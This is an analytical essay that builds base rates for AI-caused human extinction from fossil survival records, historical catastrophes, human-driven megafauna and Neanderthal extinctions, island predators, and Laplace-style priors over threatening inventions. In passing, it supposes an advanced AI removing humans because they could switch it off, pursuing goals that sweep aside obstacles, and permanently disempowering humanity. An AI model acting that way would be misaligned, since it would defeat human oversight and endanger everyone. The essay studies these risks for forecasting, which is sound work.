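A constant yearly risk is a simplification. Among fossil sea creatures, older genera survive extinction events better than young ones. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) show in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* that this need not mean that genera become hardier with age. Fragile genera die early, so the survivors tend to be robust. If the same holds for species, one that has already lasted 200,000 years is probably safer than a newly formed one. The formula also works if the risk varies, but then it bounds only the average risk over the period.

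### Survivorship bias

Anyone who looks back over their own species' past will find that it has always survived, however dangerous that past was, because an extinct species has no members left to look back. The resulting bias is called an observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, warned that for this reason many earlier limits on the risk of Earth's destruction gave "a false sense of security".

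*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the bias with a toy model. Let P be the probability that some catastrophe happened in the past, and Q the probability that humans would exist today if it did. If we look only at histories that contain humans, the share that also contain the catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P) and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q). Of the cases in which humans are still alive to examine the record, only 9% will include the catastrophe. If Q is zero, no human will ever find the catastrophe in the record, even if it was almost certain to happen. The record therefore understates the probability of the deadliest events the most.

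Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this survivorship bias for disasters that would destroy a whole planet or more. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in cosmic history, but Earth formed fairly late. From Earth's formation date and the ages of other planets, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike at most once in a billion years. Their method doesn't cover plagues or eruptions, which could kill every human but leave the planet intact.

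Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bounds by assuming that, after *Homo sapiens* appears, a further step, such as the invention of language or writing, must happen before anyone can study the species' past. They counted only the histories in which this step came before extinction. In the simplest version, the step is equally likely to happen in every year. Even if it would take 20 billion years on average, the bounds loosen by less than a factor of two, from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 and from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

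The bias is so small because species that develop science despite a high extinction rate would usually do so early in their history. Suppose species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years. A few might develop science first, but nearly all of those would do so within a few thousand years, so their scientists would find a short record of survival. Ours is long, which is evidence against such a high rate even after we allow for the bias.

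This reasoning fails if nobody could have developed science early. Suppose science takes exactly 195,000 years to develop. Every species that develops it will then have survived at least that long, so only our last 5,000 years count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this version because it leaves no room for chance. They point out that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

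That is good evidence against a fixed timetable for art and tools, but science may be different. Baum notes that the favourable climate of the past 10,000 years may have been crucial for the rise of civilisation, and that humans had lived through only one earlier warm period of this kind, which ended about 115,000 years ago. If civilisation had to wait for the climate, much of our long record of survival is less informative than it looks. Comparison with other species is then better evidence, since the fate of most of them had little to do with whether humans would exist to study them.

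### From an upper bound to a prior

An upper bound on the extinction rate excludes high rates but leaves every lower rate open, from one in a million down to one in a trillion and beyond, so it doesn't give us a prior. Our survival so far would be most likely if the rate were zero, but it can't be zero because an asteroid could wipe us out. To get a prior for the coming century, we have to choose a starting distribution over the possible rates and update it on 200,000 years without an extinction.

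The beta distribution makes this easy. If we start with Beta(a, b) and then observe n years without the event, the average estimate of the yearly risk becomes

a / (a + b + n)

A Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives an estimate of about 1 in 200,000 a year. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is a conventional choice when little is assumed, and it gives about 1 in 400,000. Baum uses 1/(3n), a formula from the engineering literature on things that have never failed, which gives 1 in 600,000. Over a century, these rates come to 0.05%, 0.025% and 0.017%. Freitas-Groff lists several of Toby Ord's estimates of the natural rate. The one based on the lifetime of *Homo sapiens* is also 1 in 400,000, and the one based on the whole genus is about 1 in 7 million.

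The starting distribution changes the result by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with other disagreements about AI. The choice between the mean and the median matters about as much. The Jeffreys estimate of 1 in 400,000 a year is a mean, and the median of the same distribution is about 1 in 880,000 a year, or 0.0114% a century. That median is almost exactly the tightest of the 2019 bounds, 0.0115% a century. The match is a coincidence, but it makes 0.0115% a fair centre for a prior about natural extinction even for someone who distrusts the two-million-year record.

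### Catastrophes since 1500

Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade, or about two a century. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted them in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, using Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Six were famines, three were epidemics and two were the world wars. Steinhardt suspects that records of earlier events are incomplete, because the number of recorded catastrophes of every kind jumps around 1500 and again around 1900.

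He also found that events ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common. An event that kills 10% of humanity should then happen about once in 500 years, which gives about a 5% chance in the next 25 years.

That figure comes from a fitted line, because there are almost no events of this size to count. *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the same essay, lists all 17 events in Steinhardt's data that killed at least 1% of the world's population, going back to 230 BC. Only two killed more than 10%, the Black Death (27%) and the Plague of Justinian (15%), and both came before 1500. The worst event since then is the Second World War, at 3.1%. Two events in roughly 2,000 years is about 10% a century, which is not far from the fitted line. A base rate between 10% and 18% a century seems reasonable for a global catastrophe from any cause. It may be a little high for the definition used here,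 which requires the deaths to fall within five years, because the two plagues lasted seven and eight.

The line must bend downward somewhere between the Black Death and extinction. If events that kill 1% of people happen 0.02 times a year and frequency falls as 1/severity all the way to extinction, events that kill 100% should happen 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5,000 years. That would be a 2% chance per century, nearly two hundred times the 0.0115% from the fossil record, and would have given humanity about a 4 in a billion billion chance of lasting 200,000 years.

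The slope is also very uncertain. Estimating it from the events in Steinhardt's list by maximum likelihood, a standard method for choosing the best-fitting curve, gives these results:

| Events used | Frequency falls as | Implied yearly chance of extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's approximate line | 1/severity | 1 in 5,000 | about 4 in a billion billion |
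| All 17 events | 1/severity^1.4 | 1 in 27,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| The 11 events since 1500 | 1/severity^2.7 | 1 in 10 million | 98% |

The answers differ by a factor of about 2,000, and the list gives no way to tell which is right. Steinhardt did not extend the line to extinction, and he found that it already fails for smaller events, since those that kill at least 0.1% are less than half as common as it predicts. There are also physical reasons to expect the line to bend near the top. A disease that kills most of its hosts has fewer people left to spread it, and survivors on remote islands are hard for an army or a famine to reach.

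Other attempts to extrapolate have the same problem. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits curves to yearly deaths in conflicts from 1400 to 2000, when the worst single year killed about 1% of humanity. A curve fitted to the deadlier half of the years gives a yearly extinction risk of about 0.01%. One fitted to the 32 deadliest years gives about 9 in a trillion, more than ten million times lower. The post argues for the lower figure as a prior, on the grounds that the deadliest years are the best guide to even deadlier ones. That is sensible for predicting a war twice as bad as any before, but predicting extinction means extending the curve a hundredfold beyond the last data point. The early data are also unreliable. Peter Brecke, who compiled them, guessed that they include only 3% to 5% of conflict deaths in 1400.

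### Freitas-Groff's known extinction threats

Another approach is to list the threats that people have said might end humanity and estimate how likely each one is to do so. Freitas-Groff included only threats with some empirical estimate, such as asteroids, exploding stars, climate change, nuclear war and engineered diseases. The weighted average probability that a threat ends humanity over 50 years is about 0.005%, and the estimates range from essentially zero to 0.056%.

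Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' 2019 figures are upper bounds on the total risk from all natural hazards together, while Freitas-Groff's average estimates the risk from one typical threat. The typical threat is the better comparison for someone who regards AI as one more threat among many. Its risk is about 0.011% a century, so in practice the choice of comparison hardly affects the number.

With equal weights, a single entry supplies about three fifths of the average, and without it the 50-year figure falls to about 0.002%. This entry, the highest estimate at 1.1 in 100,000 a year, is for a bioterrorist attack that kills eight billion people. It comes from fitting a power law, a curve of the same kind as Steinhardt's, to much smaller attacks and extending it to the whole human population. So although the class covers many threats, its average rests largely on the kind of extrapolation that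 failed for historical catastrophes. Several other entries, including those for nuclear war and nanotechnology, count permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

The estimate also depends on whether one counts years or occurrences. Most years contain no large asteroid impact, so the yearly risk is much lower than the risk from each impact. When Freitas-Groff averaged the risk per occurrence, he got about 0.12%. He suggests using a per-occurrence figure if most of the danger from AI comes soon after its arrival.

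Freitas-Groff gives two reasons to take the class seriously. The case for AI extinction rests mainly on argument, so it seems natural to compare it with other things that people argue could cause extinction. Extinction is also hard to bring about by any route, because almost everyone has to die at around the same time. He still thinks the figures are probably too low for AI. Killing everyone by accident is difficult, but a system that pursues goals might do it on purpose or keep removing whatever stands in its way. He also allows that the figures could be too high, since he included only threats that researchers had been able to study with data, and the danger from AI may be less real than those.

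### Using the record as a prior for AI

The main strength of these priors is that they don't depend on arguments about AI. For example, researchers dated the Ethiopian fossils for reasons unrelated to AI. Someone who shrinks an argument-based estimate toward the natural extinction rate is therefore unlikely to count the same evidence twice, once in the prior and again in the estimate.

The record also shows that humans are resilient. Humanity has survived ice ages, a dozen or so huge eruptions and a plague that killed more than a quarter of the population, mostly without knowing what was happening. Anyone who argues that AI will kill everyone has to explain how people in mines, on remote islands and in Antarctic research stations would die, which many stories about disasters don't do.

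But this lesson is about how hard humans are to kill, and a prior for AI also has to allow for how dangerous AI is, including that it might seek out survivors, as an asteroid does not. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limits offer no guarantee about risks our ancestors did not face, and they mention artificial general intelligence as one that future technology might bring. They used the low natural rate partly to argue that human-made risks are probably larger. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his estimate implies a risk that year of at least 1 in 3,000, over four times their loosest bound. So it would be odd to cite their paper as a reason to think that the risk from AI must be tiny.

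Baum doubts that we can learn much from the record even about natural hazards. Solar storms did no noticeable harm for most of human history, but a severe one today could shut down power grids. Air travel can now spread pandemics. A population with no subsistence farmers might not survive a collapse that its ancestors would hardly have noticed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions can make natural risks worse, but point out that their bounds still show how much the risks must have grown to reach a given level. For a natural disease to pose a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, for instance, modern life must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14.

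No such calculation is possible for advanced AI, because there is no old risk to multiply. Baum's formula gives a higher annual risk when the record of survival is shorter. In 2022, people had lived with nuclear weapons for 77 years, and 1/(3 × 77) is about 0.4% a year, more than two thousand times the natural rate from the same formula. The figure is high because 77 years of survival is weak evidence of safety, so it doesn't show that nuclear weapons are that dangerous. For advanced AI, we don't have even one year of survival to use as evidence.

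Steinhardt used his count more cautiously, as a background rate to which he added a separate risk from AI. He noted that mass deaths in the past were mostly caused by things that copy themselves, like diseases, or by groups of people acting together, like armies, and that AI systems can both copy themselves and act together. His count gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and by his own judgement AI would add about 10 percentage points. Neither his count nor the fossil record provides evidence about permanent disempowerment.

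Anyone who still wants to apply the natural extinction rate to AI has to decide how firmly to hold it. If the chance of extinction had been 10% per century, humanity would have had about a 1 in 10^91 chance of surviving the past 200,000 years. A prior built directly from that record would leave almost no room for a risk of that size, and no argument about AI could change the estimate. That is absurd, because advanced AI didn't exist during those 200,000 years. A prior based on the natural rate therefore needs the kind of heavy tail described earlier, but we can't use the fossil record to determine how heavy to make it.

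## What newly capable species did to other species

Using the natural extinction rate as a prior means treating AI as one more hazard, like an asteroid or an eruption. Someone who sees AI as a more capable agent can get a prior several hundred times higher from the same fossil record, because about half of all large land animals died out after humans spread across the world. Many people who worry about AI reason this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and argues that our fate could come to depend on machines.

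Freitas-Groff gives this reference class more weight than any other in his collection. He looks for cases in which a new species was much more capable than the existing ones. The share of existing species that died out as a result serves as a prior for human extinction by AI.

### The disappearance of the large animals

*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more in recent prehistory. Only 11 survived to the year 1000. Australia lost every land animal over 50 kg, including giant relatives of the wombat. Small animals and plants were almost unaffected.

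Researchers have argued about what caused these extinctions for 200 years, and the two serious candidates are humans and climate change. Svenning and colleagues find little support for climate change as the cause. Earlier ice ages were just as harsh and caused no such losses. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before disappearing from both. The extinctions also came at different times in different places, mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia but from about 20,000 years ago in the Americas. Where no earlier human relative had lived, the well-dated extinctions all happened around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Losses were milder in Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had lived alongside human ancestors for much longer.

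*Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (2026) still describes the roles of climate and humans in the extinctions as a subject of extensive debate. But even if climate caused half of the losses, the base rate would fall from about 50% to 25%, a small change compared with those that follow.

A species picked at random from the large animals of that time had about an even chance of dying out. Humans are not a random pick, since there are eight billion of us spread across every continent, and mammoths were never so numerous. But we are also large and breed slowly, traits that made other species vulnerable. Adaptability didn't protect many of the lost species, which could live in a wide range of climates and eat a wide range of foods.

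### The choice of denominator

Humans are a single case. Freitas-Groff thinks other clever species should count too, and as far as he knows, none of them has wiped out another species. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans. If humans wiped out 50% of megafauna species and the other seven wiped out none, the average per great ape species is 50%/8, or 6.25%. Averaged over all 450 or so primate species, it is 0.11%. He does the same for three other measures of the damage, dividing by four great ape genera and 72 primate genera where the measure counts genera (groups of closely related species).

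| What humans affected | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The choice of denominator largely determines the prior, because the columns differ by a factor of up to 450, while the rows differ by a factor of about four for humans alone. In log-odds, the three figures for megafauna species run from 0 to −6.8, a wider gap than the one between the skeptics and the worried specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. If we shrink a 10% estimate toward each figure, giving the estimate a weight of 0.2 as in the earlier examples, the median result is 39% with humans alone, 6.9% with great apes and 0.28% with primates.

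Dividing by eight amounts to a guess about what kind of newcomer AI will be. We can write the prior as

P(extinction) = q × 50%

where q is the chance that advanced AI affects us as humans affected large animals, and we assume no risk otherwise. Using great apes sets q at 1/8, and using primates sets it at 1/450.

The argument for a high q is that advanced AI would be at least as clever as humans, so less clever primates such as lemurs seem to be poor comparisons. The argument for a lower q is that we picked humans out because of what they did, and a fair count has to include species such as the orangutan, whose arrival was not followed by a wave of extinctions. Still, 1/450 seems much too low, because it implies that a system able to do a scientist's work is no more likely to resemble humans in this respect than a primate drawn at random. A q of 1/8 is easier to accept, though it depends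 on the number of living great ape species, which has nothing to do with AI.

Freitas-Groff counts only living apes, but Svenning and colleagues describe signs that earlier relatives of *Homo sapiens* also helped drive some large animals extinct in Africa and Eurasia, beginning as far back as two to four million years ago. *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe* (2025) compares Neanderthals with the modern humans who lived in Europe after the last ice age. In its simulations with human-lit fires, Neanderthals reduced the amount of vegetation large animals ate by up to 39%, and the later hunters reduced it by up to 82%. If these findings hold up, the species closest to us in ability also did damage, though less than we did. That supports a higher q than a count of chimpanzees and orangutans would suggest.

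### Averages and the speed of AI

Freitas-Groff combines these figures with others for introduced mammals. Over the first 50 years after advanced AI arrives, his weighted arithmetic mean is 6.7% and his geometric mean, which gives very small figures more influence, is 0.5%. In a more detailed part of the study, the same averages are 8.2% and 0.9%. The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the four undivided human figures. With equal weights, they account for more than four fifths of the lifetime average, which would fall from about 12% to 2.7% without them.

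It is hard to get a 50-year figure from this record because the extinctions were so slow. Freitas-Groff's dates for the megafauna losses span 36,000 years. In South America, sites where people killed now-extinct animals span about 10,000 years. At that pace, the chance of extinction in the first 50 years would be close to zero.

He therefore measures time in two ways. The first assumes that AI changes the world no faster than a biological species does, so he sets the 50-year risk from the human record to zero. The second measures time by the amount of thinking done. He estimates how many computations all human brains had performed by the time of the megafauna extinctions, then uses a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate how soon AI would perform as many. He puts the chance that this happens within ten years of AI's arrival at about 25%, and treats it as certain within 50. His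 50-year mean is about three quarters of his lifetime mean because he gives some weight to the first method. His ten-year mean is only 1.6%.

The second clock assumes that a thousand years' worth of thinking does as much damage when done in a week as when spread over a millennium. But early hunters needed time to walk across continents and have children, as well as to think, and a computer can't speed up everything that AI would need to do in the world. Freitas-Groff accepts this, noting that it may take real time to persuade or kill large numbers of people. This makes the ten-year figure especially uncertain but matters less for the lifetime risk.

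### Introduced mammals and island birds

Mammals that people carried to new places provide many more cases, and much faster ones. Rats and cats reached islands where birds had evolved without mammal predators. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, in *Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands*, studied 220 islands and found that a bird species was more likely to have disappeared from an island where more species of predatory mammal had settled. From their data, Freitas-Groff estimates that each additional predator species raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while each additional plant-eating species did not raise it. A broader estimate covering all the species that invasive mammals threaten is about 0.3% per invader.

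These figures are much lower than 50%, partly because they apply to one predator at a time. Several predators together can have a much larger effect. According to *Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals*, New Zealand has lost 40–50% of its native bird species since people arrived, and introduced predators account for more than half of those losses, or at least a fifth of all native bird species. Whether 0.6% or 20% is the better guide depends on whether the arrival of advanced AI is more like the arrival of one new predator or a succession of them, which is another version of the denominator problem.

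Island species are also unusually likely to go extinct. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* (2016) reports that 75% of recorded extinctions of land vertebrates happened on islands. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020) explains that the most vulnerable island species have little experience of mammal predators and nowhere to escape to. Humans have no experience of anything cleverer than themselves and nowhere else to go, so in this respect the island figures may be a better guide to our risk than an average over all habitats. But humans, unlike flightless birds facing rats, can study a new threat and change their behaviour within a year.

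The contrast between predators and plant-eaters is the most useful finding for estimating the risk from AI. *Scientists' warning* also reports that newly arrived predators are far more likely than newly arrived competitors to cause extinctions. The megafauna record seems to be mostly about predation as well, since Svenning and colleagues conclude that hunting, not habitat change or disease, explains why the largest animals died out. AI has no reason to hunt humans for food. If it endangers them by taking land, energy or control, it will behave more like a competitor, and competitors have done much less harm than predators.

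Freitas-Groff answers that hunting and disease are examples of a more general pattern, in which a species expands and uses its surroundings without regard for its neighbours. This fairly describes what AI pessimists fear. But an introduced deer also uses its surroundings without regard for the local birds, and the estimated effect of plant-eaters on bird extinctions is zero. Pessimists need a further reason to expect AI to be as deadly as a predator, for example that it would want to remove humans because they could switch it off.

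### Did *Homo sapiens* end the other human species?

Our own relatives may be the best case of competition, because they lived in the same places as modern humans and hunted the same animals. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) lists six other species of the genus *Homo*. By published fossil dates, four of them overlapped in time with *Homo sapiens*, and all four are now extinct. The list leaves out the Denisovans, whom researchers know mainly from DNA. If modern humans drove all four species to extinction, the base rate for close rivals is 100%. If they drove only the Neanderthals to extinction, it is 25%, and if other causes explain every case, it is zero. Freitas-Groff leaves human relatives out of his calculation.

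Most of the evidence is about Neanderthals, who disappeared around 40,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) sorts the proposed explanations into four groups, which can overlap: small population size, a changing environment, competition with modern humans, and interbreeding with them.

New DNA evidence weakens one version of the first explanation. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reports on DNA recovered from 27 Neanderthals in Belgium and France. Harmful mutations had not built up over time, so gradual genetic decay probably didn't cause their extinction. The results also weaken the idea that Neanderthals disappeared by merging into a larger population. None of the 16 Neanderthals from the past 50,000 years with suitable DNA had a recent modern human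 ancestor, whereas all 13 modern humans from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago carried Neanderthal DNA. This may be because the children of mixed couples usually grew up among modern humans.

Climate certainly affected Neanderthals. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they retreated during a cold period, probably to southwestern France, and spread out again from about 65,000 years ago. Their numbers then fell rapidly between about 45,000 and 42,000 years ago. Modern humans had reached northwestern Europe by about 47,000 years ago, early enough to have contributed to this decline. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024) reports that the area with a suitable climate was about as small when the Neanderthals vanished as in three earlier periods, which they survived.

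Something other than climate therefore seems to have made the difference, and modern humans are the obvious candidate. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) finds claims of direct confrontation unsubstantiated but suggests that the mere presence of modern humans could have kept Neanderthals out of the best territory.

Some evidence suggests that human species did not regularly drive each other extinct. If they had, extinctions should have been more common when more species were alive. Van Holstein and Foley find that extinctions within *Homo* were less common at those times, though they think competition may have helped produce this pattern by pushing species into new regions. A more capable newcomer may also be absorbed into the local population. The geneticist David Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, proposes that people with a new stone-tool technology spread into Europe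 between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago and interbred so much with the locals that their descendants, the Neanderthals, had about 95% local ancestry. AI can't interbreed with us, so we couldn't survive in this way.

Modern humans probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals, which would put the base rate for close rivals at 25% or more. But that rate is based on only four cases, and researchers understand just one of them at all well. Even recent extinctions are hard to explain. Australia has lost at least 40 mammal species since 1788, and scientists still disagree about whether cats and foxes were the main cause. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (2026), for example, is a reply to two researchers who doubt that they were.

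### Chimpanzees, mice and the meaning of "more capable"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, objects to the comparison with gorillas by pointing out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A gap in intelligence doesn't by itself give one species power over another. Carlsmith calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight".

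The objection is a serious problem for the claim that intelligent agents in general try to preserve themselves and gather resources. If that made them displace other species, clever animals should have caused many extinctions, but only humans and perhaps their extinct relatives have done so. Some of the largest biological upheavals came from organisms with little or no intelligence. Freitas-Groff mentions microbes that may have set off a global freeze by releasing oxygen, and burrowing worms that may have wiped out much of the earliest animal life.

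The usual explanation of the human exception is that humans crossed a threshold when they became able to accumulate knowledge over generations and cooperate in large groups. A chimpanzee is more capable than a mouse but can do neither. This explanation rescues the argument, because advanced AI would be past the threshold from the start, but humans are already past it too. Mammoths couldn't work out what was happening to them, whereas people can notice a threat, tell each other about it and organise against it. If crossing the threshold is what matters, the contest between humans and AI might resemble the one between modern humans and Neanderthals more than the one between humans and mammoths. If the size of the gap in capability also matters, the mammoths could still be the better guide.

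Developers can choose what to train an AI system to do, test it before release and decide not to build it, whereas other species had no comparable control over human evolution. This is a good reason to set the prior below the raw human figures, but we can't work out how far below from the fossil record. The size of the reduction depends on how well people can control AI systems' goals, which is the main subject of the arguments about AI risk. Someone who lowers the prior because developers will probably succeed, and then relies on an estimate that already assumes they will, counts that success twice.

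Combining this prior with an existing estimate can count the same evidence twice. Unlike the natural extinction rate, the fate of gorillas and mammoths is itself one of the arguments about AI. Someone who reached 10% partly by thinking about mammoths shouldn't shrink that figure toward a prior based on mammoths and treat the agreement as confirmation. It is safer to combine this prior with estimates based on the details of how developers train AI systems, because animals provide no evidence about those details.

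### Losing control without dying out

Gorillas survive, but humans decide what happens to them, which is the point of Bostrom's comparison. The human record is even more one-sided on control than on extinction. People use about half of the world's land. Monitored wildlife populations have shrunk by an average of 69% since 1970, while the projected loss of mammal species over the next century is 16%. Svenning and colleagues report genetic evidence of a steep prehistoric decline in more than 90% of 139 surviving large mammal species, and of a significant increase in none.

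This suggests that a species facing a more capable newcomer is more likely to lose resources than to die out, but Freitas-Groff's averages for the class don't show that pattern. Over 50 years, the mean share of resources controlled by the newcomer is 6.0%, slightly below the 6.7% for extinction. The resource figures include some very low entries, such as humans and their livestock making up 0.016% of the world's living matter, and he again divides by the number of apes and primates. His overall finding that AI control is much more likely than extinction therefore comes mainly from other classes, such as governments and companies, measured by the share of wealth and spending they control.

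The two averages also measure different things, since the extinction figure is a probability and the 6.0% figure is a share of resources. A newcomer certain to take 6% of resources would not threaten to disempower humanity permanently, but one with a 6% chance of taking everything would.

A species can lose control over its future even as its numbers grow. Europe's wild bison have increased more than 160-fold since the 1960s, and Svenning and colleagues attribute the recovery of the continent's large animals to people becoming more tolerant of them. If people became less tolerant, the bison could do little about it. Permanent dependence of this kind would count as an existential catastrophe for humanity, even if nobody died.

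## The record of earlier dangerous technologies

Advanced AI can also be compared with earlier inventions that might reasonably have looked like threats to human survival, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. None of them has ended humanity. Probability estimates based on that record can range from about 0.01% to 11%, depending on how many inventions are counted and what the estimator believed beforehand.

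### Estimating a rate when nothing has happened

If a list contains n threatening inventions and none of them caused extinction, the observed frequency is zero. Using that frequency as a probability would imply that the next invention can't cause extinction, which seven or even eighty cases are too few to establish. The French mathematician Laplace considered a similar problem, in which someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days and must estimate the probability that it will rise tomorrow. His answer, called the rule of succession, was (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is always less than 1.

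Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, explains the rule by means of imaginary observations. Laplace began by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record. For inventions, we add one imaginary extinction and one imaginary survival to the n real survivals. The chance that the next invention causes extinction is then

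1/(n + 2)

The Jeffreys prior adds half an extinction and half a survival, which gives

0.5/(n + 1)

Both are cases of the formula applied earlier to years without extinction, with inventions in place of years.

The choice between these two priors matters mainly because no invention has caused extinction. With no extinctions in 40 cases, the uniform prior gives 2.4%, twice the 1.2% from the Jeffreys prior. With five, they would give 14.3% and 13.4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results when the count is zero, and recommends building any available information into the prior.

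### Lists of 81, nine and seven

Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior and found that the chance of extinction within 50 years of a threatening invention is between 0.61% and 6.3%. He calculates each result as 1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of inventions on a list, so 0.61% implies a list of about 81 inventions and 6.3% implies about seven. A third result, 5.0%, implies nine.

The three numbers come from different ways of counting the same history. He picked out every invention in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions for which he could construct a story about how it might lead to something like extinction, which produced the list of 81. He then grouped the inventions into fairly distinct categories, so that a new device that made an older one obsolete would not count as a new kind of threat, and got nine.

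He estimated the number seven rather than listing seven technologies. He worked out what share of the technologies now emerging come with plausible claims of extinction risk, then used that share to estimate how many past technologies he would have found threatening at the time. The highest of his three results depends on this estimate.

His weighted average of the three is 3.9%, which is the source of the 4% prior in the earlier worked examples. That figure is a mean, and a Jeffreys prior updated to the same mean has a median of only about 1.9%, because it gives some probability to much higher rates. Someone using this class in the shrinkage formula should therefore centre the bell curve near 2%. With a weight of 0.2 on a 10% estimate, this lowers the median result from 4.8% to 2.8%.

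Freitas-Groff also gives figures for the first ten years after an invention, which run from 0.54% to 5.9%. They are close to the 50-year figures, even though the period is a fifth as long, because the formula contains no term for time. They are slightly lower only because the lists behind them are slightly longer (91 inventions instead of 81, for example), presumably since they include inventions that are more than ten but less than 50 years old. The figures therefore don't show how the danger from AI would be spread over time.

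### How much the starting distribution contributes

The table shows the chance of extinction from the next threatening invention under four starting distributions. The second column gives that chance for the first invention, before there is any record.

| Starting distribution | First invention | After 7 | After 9 | After 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
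| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 0.61% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.93% | 0.92% | 0.55% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

With seven inventions, the answers differ by a factor of about 90.

The uniform and Jeffreys priors both start from an even chance that the first threatening invention kills everyone, which is hard to believe. By Davidson's arithmetic, done for a different question, the Jeffreys prior implies an 82% chance of at least one success in the first ten trials, and the uniform prior implies 91%. Anyone who held either prior would therefore have expected one of the first ten threatening inventions to end humanity. Freitas-Groff expects his extinction figures to be too high, because they start from 50% and leave out everything else we know, and he suggests treating them as an upper bound.

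Davidson faced the same problem when he tried to forecast when AI would be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. He treated each year since 1956, when the field of AI began, as a failed attempt. Laplace's rule then gave a 20% chance of success between 2020 and 2036, but only because the rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. He therefore chose a first-year probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on other ambitious technologies that scientists have seriously tried to build. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. With a first-year probability of 1 in 300, the chance of success by 2036 fell to 4%.

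His method transfers easily to dangerous inventions. If the first invention has a 1 in N chance of causing extinction and we add v imaginary extinctions, the chance after n harmless inventions is

1/(N + n/v)

The third row of the table uses N = 100 and v = 1. Nine harmless inventions lower the probability only from 1% to 0.92%. If we instead start from 0.12%, Freitas-Groff's average risk per occurrence for known extinction threats, they make almost no difference. Someone who already thought such inventions were unlikely to kill everyone learns very little from nine harmless ones.

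Beta(0.01, 1) also starts at 1% but falls much faster. It gives a 79% chance that the true rate is below one in ten billion, and most of its 1% average comes from a small chance that the rate is very high. Seven harmless inventions are good evidence against very high rates, so the average drops to 0.12%. This prior suits someone who thinks that inventions are either almost incapable of causing extinction or quite likely to cause it. Davidson would probably reject it, since he argues that numbers of imaginary successes outside a narrow range have odd consequences, and he prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

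A milder version of the same idea is easier to defend. It gives an even chance that no invention could ever kill everyone and otherwise uses the Jeffreys prior. After nine harmless categories, the chance that the next causes extinction is about 0.8%, compared with 5% under the Jeffreys prior alone. The record favours the view that inventions can't cause extinction, because a clean record is certain if that view is true but had only a 19% chance under the Jeffreys prior.

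### What the record excludes

The threshold method used earlier for natural extinction needs no starting distribution, and it works for inventions too. If every threatening invention had the same, independent chance p of causing extinction, n harmless inventions in a row would have a 1% chance when

p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

Freitas-Groff calculates an upper limit on the rate of catastrophe of 5.5% from the long list of technologies and 49% from the short one. If the true rate were above a list's limit, a record as clean as that list's would have had less than a 1% chance of occurring.

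A 95% upper limit, used in place of his 99% one, is about 3/n after no events in n trials (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009, *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*). For 81 inventions this gives 3.7%, close to the exact 3.6%. The approximation is poor for short records. For seven inventions it gives 43%, well above the exact 35%.

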